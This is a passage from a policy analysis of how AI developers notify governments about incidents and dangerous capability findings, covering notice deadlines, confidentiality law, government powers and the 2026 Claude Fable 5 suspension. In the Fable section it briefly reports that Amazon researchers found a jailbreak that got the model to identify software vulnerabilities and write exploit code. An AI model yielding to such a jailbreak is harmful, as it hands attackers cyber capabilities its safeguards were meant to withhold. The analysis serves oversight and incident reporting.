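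OpenAI answered two days later. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as the company was "confident" it had identified an incident. He gave no timeline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He admitted the company should have been "a lot faster" in Australia.

Lehane's promise sets the shortest possible deadline, "immediately", but that deadline runs from confirmation. If OpenAI had made the same promise before the Medicare incident, it could still have kept it while sending its e-mail on 10 September, by arguing that it became confident only after weeks of validation. The promise is also weaker than what OpenAI had told Australia nine days earlier, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said at a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information"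 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

Lehane's defence was that some governments prefer a deep analysis before the company contacts them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. This is a reason to let each government choose, but a developer still needs a rule for governments that have not chosen. It could send them a short notice within 24 hours of reasonable belief, and use it to ask how much detail they want and how often.

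Australia may soon set its own deadline. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A parliamentary committee has since called for clear reporting deadlines, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the length of the reporting period was still unclear when the government announced its plans. If legislators choose 72 hours but count from when an incident is confirmed, a company could repeat the delay of 2026 without breaking the law.

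### A deadline for a capability finding

No event such as a break-in or theft marks the day a model becomes able to help novices make a pathogen. In the earlier example, a 72-hour deadline for notice would fall on 18 February if counted from when the biology model crossed the alert threshold, on 4 March if counted from the ambiguous test results, or on 18 March if counted from the decision to strengthen safeguards.

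The decision to strengthen safeguards has a recorded date, but the developer controls when it decides, just as a listed company controls when it decides that an incident is material. If the committee had postponed its decision from 15 March to 10 April, the notice would have been due on 13 April, a week before release.

A deadline that runs from reasonable belief works less well for capabilities than for incidents. An altered log is fairly strong evidence that something happened, but two virologists can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a novice could use the model's advice. In such a case, a regulator would struggle to establish the day the developer's belief became reasonable.

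The date of a test is easier to establish, because the computers that run it record the time. A drafter can use that date to limit how long the developer may deliberate, much as the US nuclear defect rule requires an interim report from a company that has not finished its evaluation in 60 days. For example:

"We will notify CAISI within 72 hours of deciding that a model needs stronger safeguards. If a test listed in our framework cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, and we have not settled the question 21 days after the first result, we will send an interim notice that day."

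The developer in the example would have to send its notice by 18 March. If the committee postponed its decision to 10 April, the interim notice would be due on 22 March, which would still give officials 29 days before release. A limit of a few hours would add little because the tests take weeks, and 72 hours is enough to write a short account of a decision the developer has already made.

The developer could still avoid the 21-day limit by delaying the test, or by training the model a little further and treating the result as a new model with a new deadline. The clause should therefore require the test before staff outside the testing team use the model, and should count later versions as the same model until a test shows they are below the threshold.

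## Writing the notice and protecting what it says

A developer with 72 hours to warn a government about a dangerous model can fit a useful notice on two pages. Deciding how much each recipient should see is harder. The details that let a biologist check the warning could also help someone make a weapon. US confidentiality rules mostly cover business secrets, cyber threats and incident reports, not warnings about biology.

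### What to put in the notice

California's incident form is a poor template because it has no field for test results or safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a better one in its list of contents for the company's public risk reports, which includes test results, safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. But those reports are for general readers and do not ask officials to do anything. A notice to a government should cover:

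- The model and its status. An internal name will do if officials can match it to later notices. They also need to know whether the model is in training, in use by staff or close to release.
- The threshold, in the framework's own words, and whether the developer has concluded that the model crossed it or merely cannot rule that out.
- The test evidence and its uncertainty, including how many people took part, the margin of error, and what the developer did not test.
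- The safeguards that already work, those still in development, and any known weaknesses.
- Who has access to the model, including outside testers and anyone using a version that complies with every request.
- What the developer wants the government to do, and by when.
- A contact who can answer technical questions, and a list of the other recipients.

A developer writing a notice can easily forget to include what it is asking the government to do. An official who receives alarming test results without a request may reasonably assume that the developer has the problem under control.

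### Three reasons for secrecy

A developer might withhold part of a notice because it is a trade secret, an information hazard or national security information. The three need different treatment because they differ in who would suffer from a leak and who can permit disclosure.

Trade secrets include training methods and the release dates of unannounced models. Leaking these secrets would mainly hurt the developer, which can disclose them whenever it likes. Many also expire. For example, a release date is no longer secret once the model is out.

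Publishing an information hazard, such as the steps of a weapons project that a model helps with most, endangers the public even if the developer consents. The information may stay dangerous for decades. A legal exemption can let the government refuse a records request, but it can't stop a hacker from stealing the notice or an official from carelessly forwarding it. The best protection is to leave the hazardous detail out of the written notice and give it in person to the few officials who need it.

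The government decides who may read national security information. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime, and the developer cannot waive the restriction even for its own engineers.

A passage can be sensitive for more than one reason. A list of the questions that a safety filter blocks would help a competitor copy the filter, and would also show an attacker what to ask. The developer should therefore mark each sensitive passage with every reason that applies. If it marks the whole notice "confidential", an official in a hurry cannot tell which parts they may share with a health department.

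### Public records laws and their gaps

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least where the company keeps the information private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A developer should get that assurance in writing before it sends anything.

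Exemption 4 suits trade secrets better than information hazards. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that information must be commercial in itself, so a company cannot rely on the exemption just because disclosure would hurt its business. A model's test scores probably qualify, because the model is a product. An account of where novices struggle in making a pathogen may not qualify, because it is arguably just biology.

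Agencies once withheld dangerous but unclassified information under a different exemption. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2011, in a case about Navy maps showing the possible effects of explosions at a weapons depot. An agency that wants to withhold a biological detail now generally has to classify it, treat it as a law enforcement record or find a statute that specifically exempts it. A 2002 statute exempts pathogen laboratories' reports of thefts, losses and releases, but it does not cover AI developers.

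California's exemption has a similar gap. The reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports. A voluntary warning that a model may have reached a biological threshold is none of these. Cal OES would have to rely on general exemptions, one of which requires the public interest in secrecy to clearly outweigh the interest in disclosure. Cal OES could probably show this for details about a pathogen, but the developer would not know in advance how a judge would weigh the two interests.

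The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also exempts incident reports from the state's records law, along with copies that the state's AI office, DIGIT, sends to other government bodies. The exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, which would apply the Freedom of Information Act to any copy they received. In an apparent drafting error, the text exempts summaries of internal risk filed under section 1421, although the duty to file them is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. DIGIT can recommend corrections in its annual report, but the first report is not due until 2028.

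Officials in California and New York can also pass reports on. Before doing so, California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Considering these risks is optional in New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This should be safer than e-mail, though more people would hold each report.

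RAISE's redaction rules apply to the documents a developer publishes, not to those it files privately with DIGIT. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A notification clause could include both duties, so that an investigator could later compare the state's redacted copy with the complete notice.

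In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It mentions public and national security as well as trade secrets, so it suits information hazards better than Exemption 4 does. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it, but they can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable agreement. Anyone can request documents under the EU's separate access rules. The Commission may withhold commercial information under those rules only if no overriding public interest favours disclosure, but that condition does not apply to the exception for public security.

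### The US law on shared cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the strongest US protection for cyber findings. It exempts shared information from federal and state records laws, preserves companies' trade secret protection and legal privilege, and limits how agencies can use the information, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A software flaw that a model discovered would probably count as an indicator. A general finding that the model is good at hacking might not, and a finding about pathogens would not.

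The act is also close to expiring. It lapsed in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. Congress then attached another short extension to a temporary funding bill (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026), and that extension ends on December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). On November 30, lawmakers still had not agreed on how to fund the government after the December 11 deadline (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*).

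During a lapse, companies may still share information but cannot rely on the act's protections, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explained after the first lapse. A developer should therefore check whether the act is in force on the day it sends a cyber notice. Industry groups told Congress that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearing house through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws.

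### When the government can classify the details

Executive Order 13526, the main US order on classification since 2010, lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could damage national security. The subjects it lists include weapons of mass destruction. A developer's own biological tests, run on its own computers with its own money, would usually fall outside the order. But if an agency repeats the tests, or compares them with intelligence about a terrorist group, it can classify its own results.

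Nuclear information is different because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The government maintains that this applies even to data that private citizens produce themselves, but no court has definitively ruled on this. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. If a model produced an accurate weapon design, the developer might be holding restricted data, and its staff would have no lawful way to check. They should keep the model's answer out of the notice, stop copying it, and call the National Nuclear Security Administration for instructions.

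Classification causes problems for a company whose staff lack clearances. The agency might confirm that the warning is serious but be unable to explain why to the people building the safeguards. A clearance normally requires US citizenship, which many AI researchers do not have, as well as a government sponsor and months of checks. Even an eligible engineer who applied on the day of the notice would probably not have one before the model's release.

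A developer can reduce the problem by getting security clearances for a few staff in advance, including someone senior enough to delay a release. It can also ask the agency for an unclassified version of its reply, such as "block questions on this topic more strictly", without the intelligence behind it. In a life-threatening emergency, the executive order allows agency heads to disclose classified information to people without clearances, but a developer cannot rely on this.

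### One notice in three versions

Suppose the developer of the biology model in the earlier example sends its notice on 17 March 2027, two days after deciding that the model needs stronger safeguards. The fullest version goes to the FBI, whose staff can read classified information:

> On 15 March we decided that Model B, an unreleased general-purpose model, needs stronger safeguards. We cannot rule out that it has reached our threshold for helping novices make a known pathogen. In a test with 60 novices, those using the model scored 9 points higher out of 100 on planning tasks than those using only the internet. The uncertainty range is 1 to 17 points, and our threshold is 15. We did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans. The model helped most at two of the six stages we tested, and we will name those two in person. A filter for questions about them should be ready on 10 April.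 Until then, 140 employees can use the model, and 12 of them can use a version that never refuses. We plan to release Model B on 20 April. Please tell us by 5 April whether the two stages match any threat you know about. Our duty officer answers the number below at all hours. CAISI and Cal OES also have notices under reference 2027-03.

CAISI would receive the same text with a request to repeat the test. The version for Cal OES is shorter:

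> On 15 March we decided that an unreleased model needs stronger safeguards, because we cannot rule out that it could help novices make a known pathogen. We know of no misuse. About 140 employees can use the model, and we plan to release it with new safeguards on 20 April. The FBI and CAISI have our test results under reference 2027-03. Please alert the state health department, and call our duty officer on the number below before sending this notice to anyone else.

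The developer has removed the test scores because Cal OES probably has no one to interpret them, and because California's specific exemption from records requests doesn't cover this notice. It has also removed the reference to the two stages, which would show a reader where to look for hazardous detail, and the number of people with the unrestricted version, which would be more useful to a thief than to a health official. The release date is a trade secret, but the health department needs it to prepare.

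The public version appears on 20 April, in the model's transparency report:

> Before releasing this model, we could not rule out that it could help novices make a known pathogen, so we strengthened its safeguards. We made that decision on 15 March and notified the FBI, CAISI and Cal OES on 17 March. We have left out detailed test results to protect public safety.

The published version omits the requests to officials and the number of staff with access, since readers can do nothing with them. Publishing in March would have told thieves that the company held a dangerous model whose safeguards weren't ready. By 20 April that risk had mostly passed, and readers can check that the notice went out within 72 hours of the decision. If the FBI had replied that one of the stages matched a classified threat, neither Cal OES nor the public would have learned of it.

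### How outsiders could check a confidential notice

Critics of confidential notices can fairly object that a company could send nothing, or one vague paragraph, and still claim to have kept its promise. This objection is stronger in the United States, where the White House has not published its framework for testing models and officials have not publicly confirmed past notices. Secrecy also limits what others can learn from a notice. According to the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Ziosi and others, the law is meant to generate evidence for future policy, but Cal OES's annual reports will contain only anonymised totals for incidents, so they won't show whether a particular company filed a report or gave an advance warning.

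The case for secrecy is strong for a notice's contents but much weaker for its existence. A developer can publish that it sent a notice, with the date and recipient, without helping anyone make a pathogen. Even the date can reveal that a valuable model exists, so the developer could wait to publish it until the model's release, or for six months if it never releases the model. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows DIGIT to consider additional "publication requirements", so New York might be able to require something similar for incident reports. The recipient could also publish a list of the notices it receives, which would be better evidence than the developer's own statement.

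A developer can make later changes to its notice detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. An inspector with the notice could recalculate the hash and confirm that the document existed in that form when the developer published the hash. The developer should add random characters to the file first, or an outsider could guess the wording of a short notice and test each guess. The hash wouldn't prove that the developer sent the notice, so the inspector would also need the recipient's acknowledgement.

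Someone independent has to read the notice to judge its quality, which a date or hash can't establish. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who must have no financial interest in the company. They see almost everything and publish their opinion of the report and its redactions. However, Anthropic promises such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, in which case the review may be private. A biological finding would therefore not trigger a review unless the trust requested it. A developer could extend the arrangement by giving reviewers every government notice and asking them to state publicly whether it was prompt, accurate and specific enough to act on. Reviewers without clearances could still read what the developer sent, though not a classified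 reply.

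## What a government can do once it has been told

A government that learns of a dangerous AI model can test it, warn the people most at risk and help them prepare, even without power over the developer. But it needs legal authority to demand information, limit or reverse a release, or impose a penalty. The EU has had that authority since August 2026, and Britain mostly lacks it. No US statute plainly lets officials hold back a model because it has crossed a capability threshold, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline with an export control letter.

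### Responses that need no power over the developer

In the earlier example, the developer of the biology model sends its notice on 17 March and releases the model on 20 April, so officials have 34 days.

A government should start by testing the model, because the other responses waste money if the developer's warning is wrong. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. After release, any agency with an account can test it, though only with the safeguards on.

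If the finding concerns cyberattacks, officials can help fix the software flaws that the model might exploit, for instance through the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearing house. Operators can install a patch without knowing which model prompted it. But power and water utilities often can't switch off equipment to update it, so a month may be too short for them.

If the finding concerns biology, officials can ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for particular sequences and check customers more closely. Thirty-four days is enough to add known sequences to an existing list. US officials have mostly relied on guidance and funding conditions to encourage screening, so some companies could ignore the request. Screening also does not stop someone from taking a pathogen from a laboratory or nature.

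Meanwhile, health agencies can tell hospital laboratories what to test for, add the pathogen to wastewater sampling and check their stocks of treatments. The testing and sampling could reveal an outbreak days earlier, including a natural one, though none of these steps prevents an attack.

Officials can also help the developer protect the model's weights. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to steal models and how, and government specialists can, with the company's permission, try to break into its systems. This help is most urgent before the safeguards are ready.

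### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

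Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government therefore caused the suspension, although its order did not formally apply to American users.

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

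The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat and had 90 minutes to comply.

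Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of CAISI's view.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On June 26, the Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos for a list of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

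Anthropic made promises to the government in return. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. Steptoe, a law firm, adds that Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

One of these promises partly replaces the notification clause that Anthropic had dropped four months earlier. The company now says it will "notify appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also promises officials early access to test models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security before their broad release. But the promise to notify has no deadline and does not cover the crossing of a capability threshold, and the promise of early access could exclude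 a model that is never broadly released.

Officials knew about Fable before its launch, since the US government and UK AISI had both helped to test its safeguards. A later finding by a third party led to the order. A notification clause should therefore require a second notice when someone defeats a safeguard that the developer described in the first notice.

Officials also need a way to judge such a finding. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. An agency should repeat these tests itself, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

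### What US law allows before any harm

The table shows what US officials could do about a model that has crossed a threshold but harmed nobody.

| Power | Demand test results? | Delay or reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the power is in force | Untested |
| Export controls | In practice, as a condition of a licence | Only for foreign nationals, and contested |
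| Emergency economic powers | About foreign dealings | Only for foreign dealings, and doubtful |
| Federal procurement | As a condition of a contract | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, in an investigation | Only through a settlement or legal proceedings |
| State attorneys general | Yes, in an investigation | Usually only through a settlement or court order |

The Defense Production Act is best suited to getting information. President Biden used its information-gathering power for his AI reporting rule. A later president could use the same power to demand the biology model's test results, but would face the same dispute over whether such information concerns national defence. The act also contains a stronger power to compel companies. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the president can put government orders ahead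 of other customers' orders, which is routine, and could use this to get testers priority access to an existing product.

An order not to release a model would probably have to rely on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, and courts are sceptical when officials derive vast authority from ambiguous wording. An agency would also first have to check that Congress had renewed the act, since most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

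The act's compulsory powers could also make a model less safe. In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An expert quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

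Export controls are faster because the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular export, without first making a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of the Fable order was unprecedented.

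The main legal dispute is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner asks its model a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt it. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules on releases within the country exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. In January, the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not.

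An order about the weights would have a stronger legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. If the developer of the biology model employed foreign researchers who handled its weights, Commerce could plausibly require a licence before they continued. But this might remove the people building the safeguards, and it would not stop a release to Americans.

The Fable order went further only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that this made selective compliance impossible. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the case for the government, which is that a fast, sweeping suspension prevents a dangerous export while officials examine the technical evidence. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one if the government takes weeks and does not explain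 what the developer must fix.

The president's emergency economic powers are a worse fit. They require a declared emergency over a foreign threat, and they cover dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so they would not stop Americans from using a model. The statute that grants these powers also protects "informational materials", which, according to Harvard Law Review, arguably include a model's answers. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the same statute.

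The government has more freedom as a customer. It can refuse to buy a model, or write testing and notification into a contract, which would make a voluntary promise enforceable. But losing federal contracts does not stop a company from selling to everyone else. The Pentagon tried to apply wider pressure by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, but an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that this went beyond what the statute allows.

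The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A developer that publicly claimed to have notified the government when it hadn't might be deceiving customers, but the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to their choices. To call the release itself unfair, the FTC would have to show that the model had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The developer would answer that its safeguards made injury unlikely. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

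State attorneys general can bring similar cases under consumer protection laws. California's can also enforce SB 53, and New York's can enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. Neither act lets them block a release merely because a model has crossed a threshold.

Officials may not need to use any of these powers if a developer expects that they will. Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was limiting the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. The company complied but objected to making such requests "the long-term default".

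### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission several powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026:

- It can require a developer to provide documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code.
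- It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls the measures in the third item requests, but a developer can be fined for refusing one, so they work much like orders. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can act before anyone is harmed.

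The AI Office used the first of these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. The requests did not limit any model's release. But a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers can be fined for that alone, whereas a vague notice to CAISI carries no such penalty. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission also has grounds to examine the model.

Developers would probably contest a recall by arguing that the evidence did not justify it. The Act allows a recall where "necessary and appropriate". It expressly requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for measures to reduce a risk, but not before a recall. If the Commission had received Amazon's report about Fable, it could have chosen to evaluate the model and test whether other models wrote the same code before taking Fable away from its users. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any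 fine.

Timing is a weakness because the Commission might well start its examination after the public has the model. In the earlier example, the Model Report is due on 20 April, the day of release. A developer could also argue that the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall do not apply to a model it has never placed on the EU market.

### What Britain lacks

Britain has no law requiring a developer to report a dangerous model, hand over test results, admit inspectors or delay a release, and so no penalties for refusing. British regulators can deal with some related problems, such as misuse of personal data or illegal online content, but they cannot act against a model merely because it can provide information about pathogens. Ministers can make emergency regulations when a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. A finding that a model might help a novice would probably not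 meet that test.

The Fable suspension showed how little control Britain had. UK AISI had helped test the safeguards, yet British customers lost access because of a decision in Washington. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. If UK AISI had found Fable dangerous and Anthropic had disagreed, Britain could have warned its hospitals and utilities and asked Washington to act. But it had no AI law under which to order the model's withdrawal.

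### Whether a notice without powers is useless

A developer could send officials a complete and timely notice, ignore their reply and release the model anyway, so critics can reasonably question what the notice achieves. Their objection is strongest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and when defenders need much more time than the notice gives them. For example, a month's warning does little against a pathogen that has no treatment.

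Preparation can reduce the harm even if the developer releases the model. Once a water company fixes a software flaw, attackers cannot use any model to exploit it, including a stolen model or one whose developer never warned anybody. A hospital laboratory that can identify a pathogen will be better prepared whoever releases it. A two-page notice takes a developer little effort, so these benefits justify sending one even to a government that cannot stop the model's release.

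The Fable episode supports both sides. The government eventually obtained a better filter and a closer working relationship with Anthropic, which could have provided both without taking the model away from its customers. But according to Sacks, Anthropic refused to act until the government forced it to. If he is right, a warning alone would have changed little.

The remedy is to give the government a limited power to delay a release while officials test the model, with published criteria and a fixed end date. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Until such a law exists, a developer can write a short delay into its own clause: "We will not release the model until 30 days after our notice, unless CAISI tells us sooner that it has finished its tests." In the biology example, this clause would have allowed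 a release from 16 April, so the developer could have kept its planned date of 20 April.

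## Checking whether governments were told about biological thresholds in 2025

Between May and August 2025, four developers published biological findings that a government would have wanted to know about early. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a new model as a precaution, Google reported that a model had reached a warning level, and xAI reported that Grok 4 outscored human experts on a virology test. No public confirmation has been found that any of them notified a government of these findings, though they may have given notice privately. Only Anthropic had firmly promised to notify a government.

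### Four grades of evidence

A framework's text usually shows whether the developer had to give notice. It is harder to tell whether the developer did, because notices are normally confidential, so an outsider has to grade whatever evidence is public:

- Confirmed: the developer or a government says that the developer gave notice of the finding. A government's word is worth more, because the developer has an interest in appearing to have kept its promise.
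- Tested: a government body tested the model before release.
- Engaged: the developer describes its work with governments in general terms, without linking it to the model.
- Silent: neither side has said anything relevant.

Testing before release shows that a government had the model, but not that anyone told it about a threshold decision. Testers often start before the developer has decided anything. If CAISI had received the biology model in the earlier example on 1 March, its staff could have tested it for two weeks before the developer decided on 15 March to strengthen the safeguards. They would not have known about that decision unless someone told them. They might also have been testing something else, such as whether hackers could take control of the model. The testers may also work for a different government from the one in the clause.

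Each grade measures the evidence of notification rather than the developer's conduct. A developer graded "silent" may have told a government more, in a detailed classified notice, than one graded "confirmed", which may have sent only a single line.

| Model | Finding published | Did the framework require a notice? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | Probably | Tested |
| ChatGPT agent | July 17 | No clause found | Tested (UK), engaged (US) |
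| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1 | Not for a warning level alone | Engaged (provisional) |
| Grok 4 | August 20 | No clause found | Silent (provisional) |

### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's notification clause was already in force, and the release was the first clear test of it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a factor of up to 2.8 acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk, so the result fell just inside the acceptable range. But each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 points, and at the extremes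 of those margins the factor would have been about 1.3 or 6.3. Every participant made critical errors.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where a score below 50% would have counted as evidence that the model was safely under the threshold and a score above 80% as evidence that it had crossed it. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

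Whether this triggered the clause depends on whether Opus 4 "requires" stronger protections, and Anthropic's documents are inconsistent on this. One chapter of the system card lists the ASL-3 Standard as "required" for Opus 4, while the introduction describes the safeguards as "precautionary" and "provisional". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic was still evaluating whether the safeguards were necessary and might return the model to ASL-2. It also says that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model these protections before it knew whether the model would need them. Anthropic could therefore argue that it adopted the stronger protections voluntarily and that the clause never applied.

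The policy's text favours the opposite reading, so a notice was probably due. According to the glossary in version 2.2, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Standard when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", and the company could not certify Opus 4. The policy also required Anthropic to act as though such a model had crossed the threshold. The text is slightly less clear because Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might "choose" to apply the safeguards when it could not rule out the risk.

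There is good but indirect evidence that the US government learned of the finding. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and UK AISI jointly tested Opus 4 before release, and their tests covered biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that both institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report". Under Anthropic's policy, such a report contains the test findings and deployment recommendations, so officials would have learned from it most of what a good notice contains. Anthropic also says in the system card that it shares its complete assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with the partners that test its models before release.

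This case falls just short of "confirmed" because "will receive" describes a plan, and the system card does not give a delivery date or say that Anthropic told the institute about the ASL-3 decision. If the report arrived after May 22, officials would have learned of the decision from the public announcement. A promise to notify a particular government body means little if publishing a web page fulfils it, though Anthropic might argue that the announcement was itself a notice.

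Anthropic was also in regular contact with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested its models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. But the ASL-3 decision rested on biological findings, and the new real-time filters initially covered only biological weapons, so the agency would have had no particular reason to hear about the decision.

Anthropic's later publications do not establish whether it notified any government. The main text of the activation report describes the new safeguards in detail but does not mention a notice. Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, does not record one either. The company has used that log to admit failings, including its disclosure in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But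 it had never promised to log its notices to government, so the missing entry is weak evidence that it sent none.

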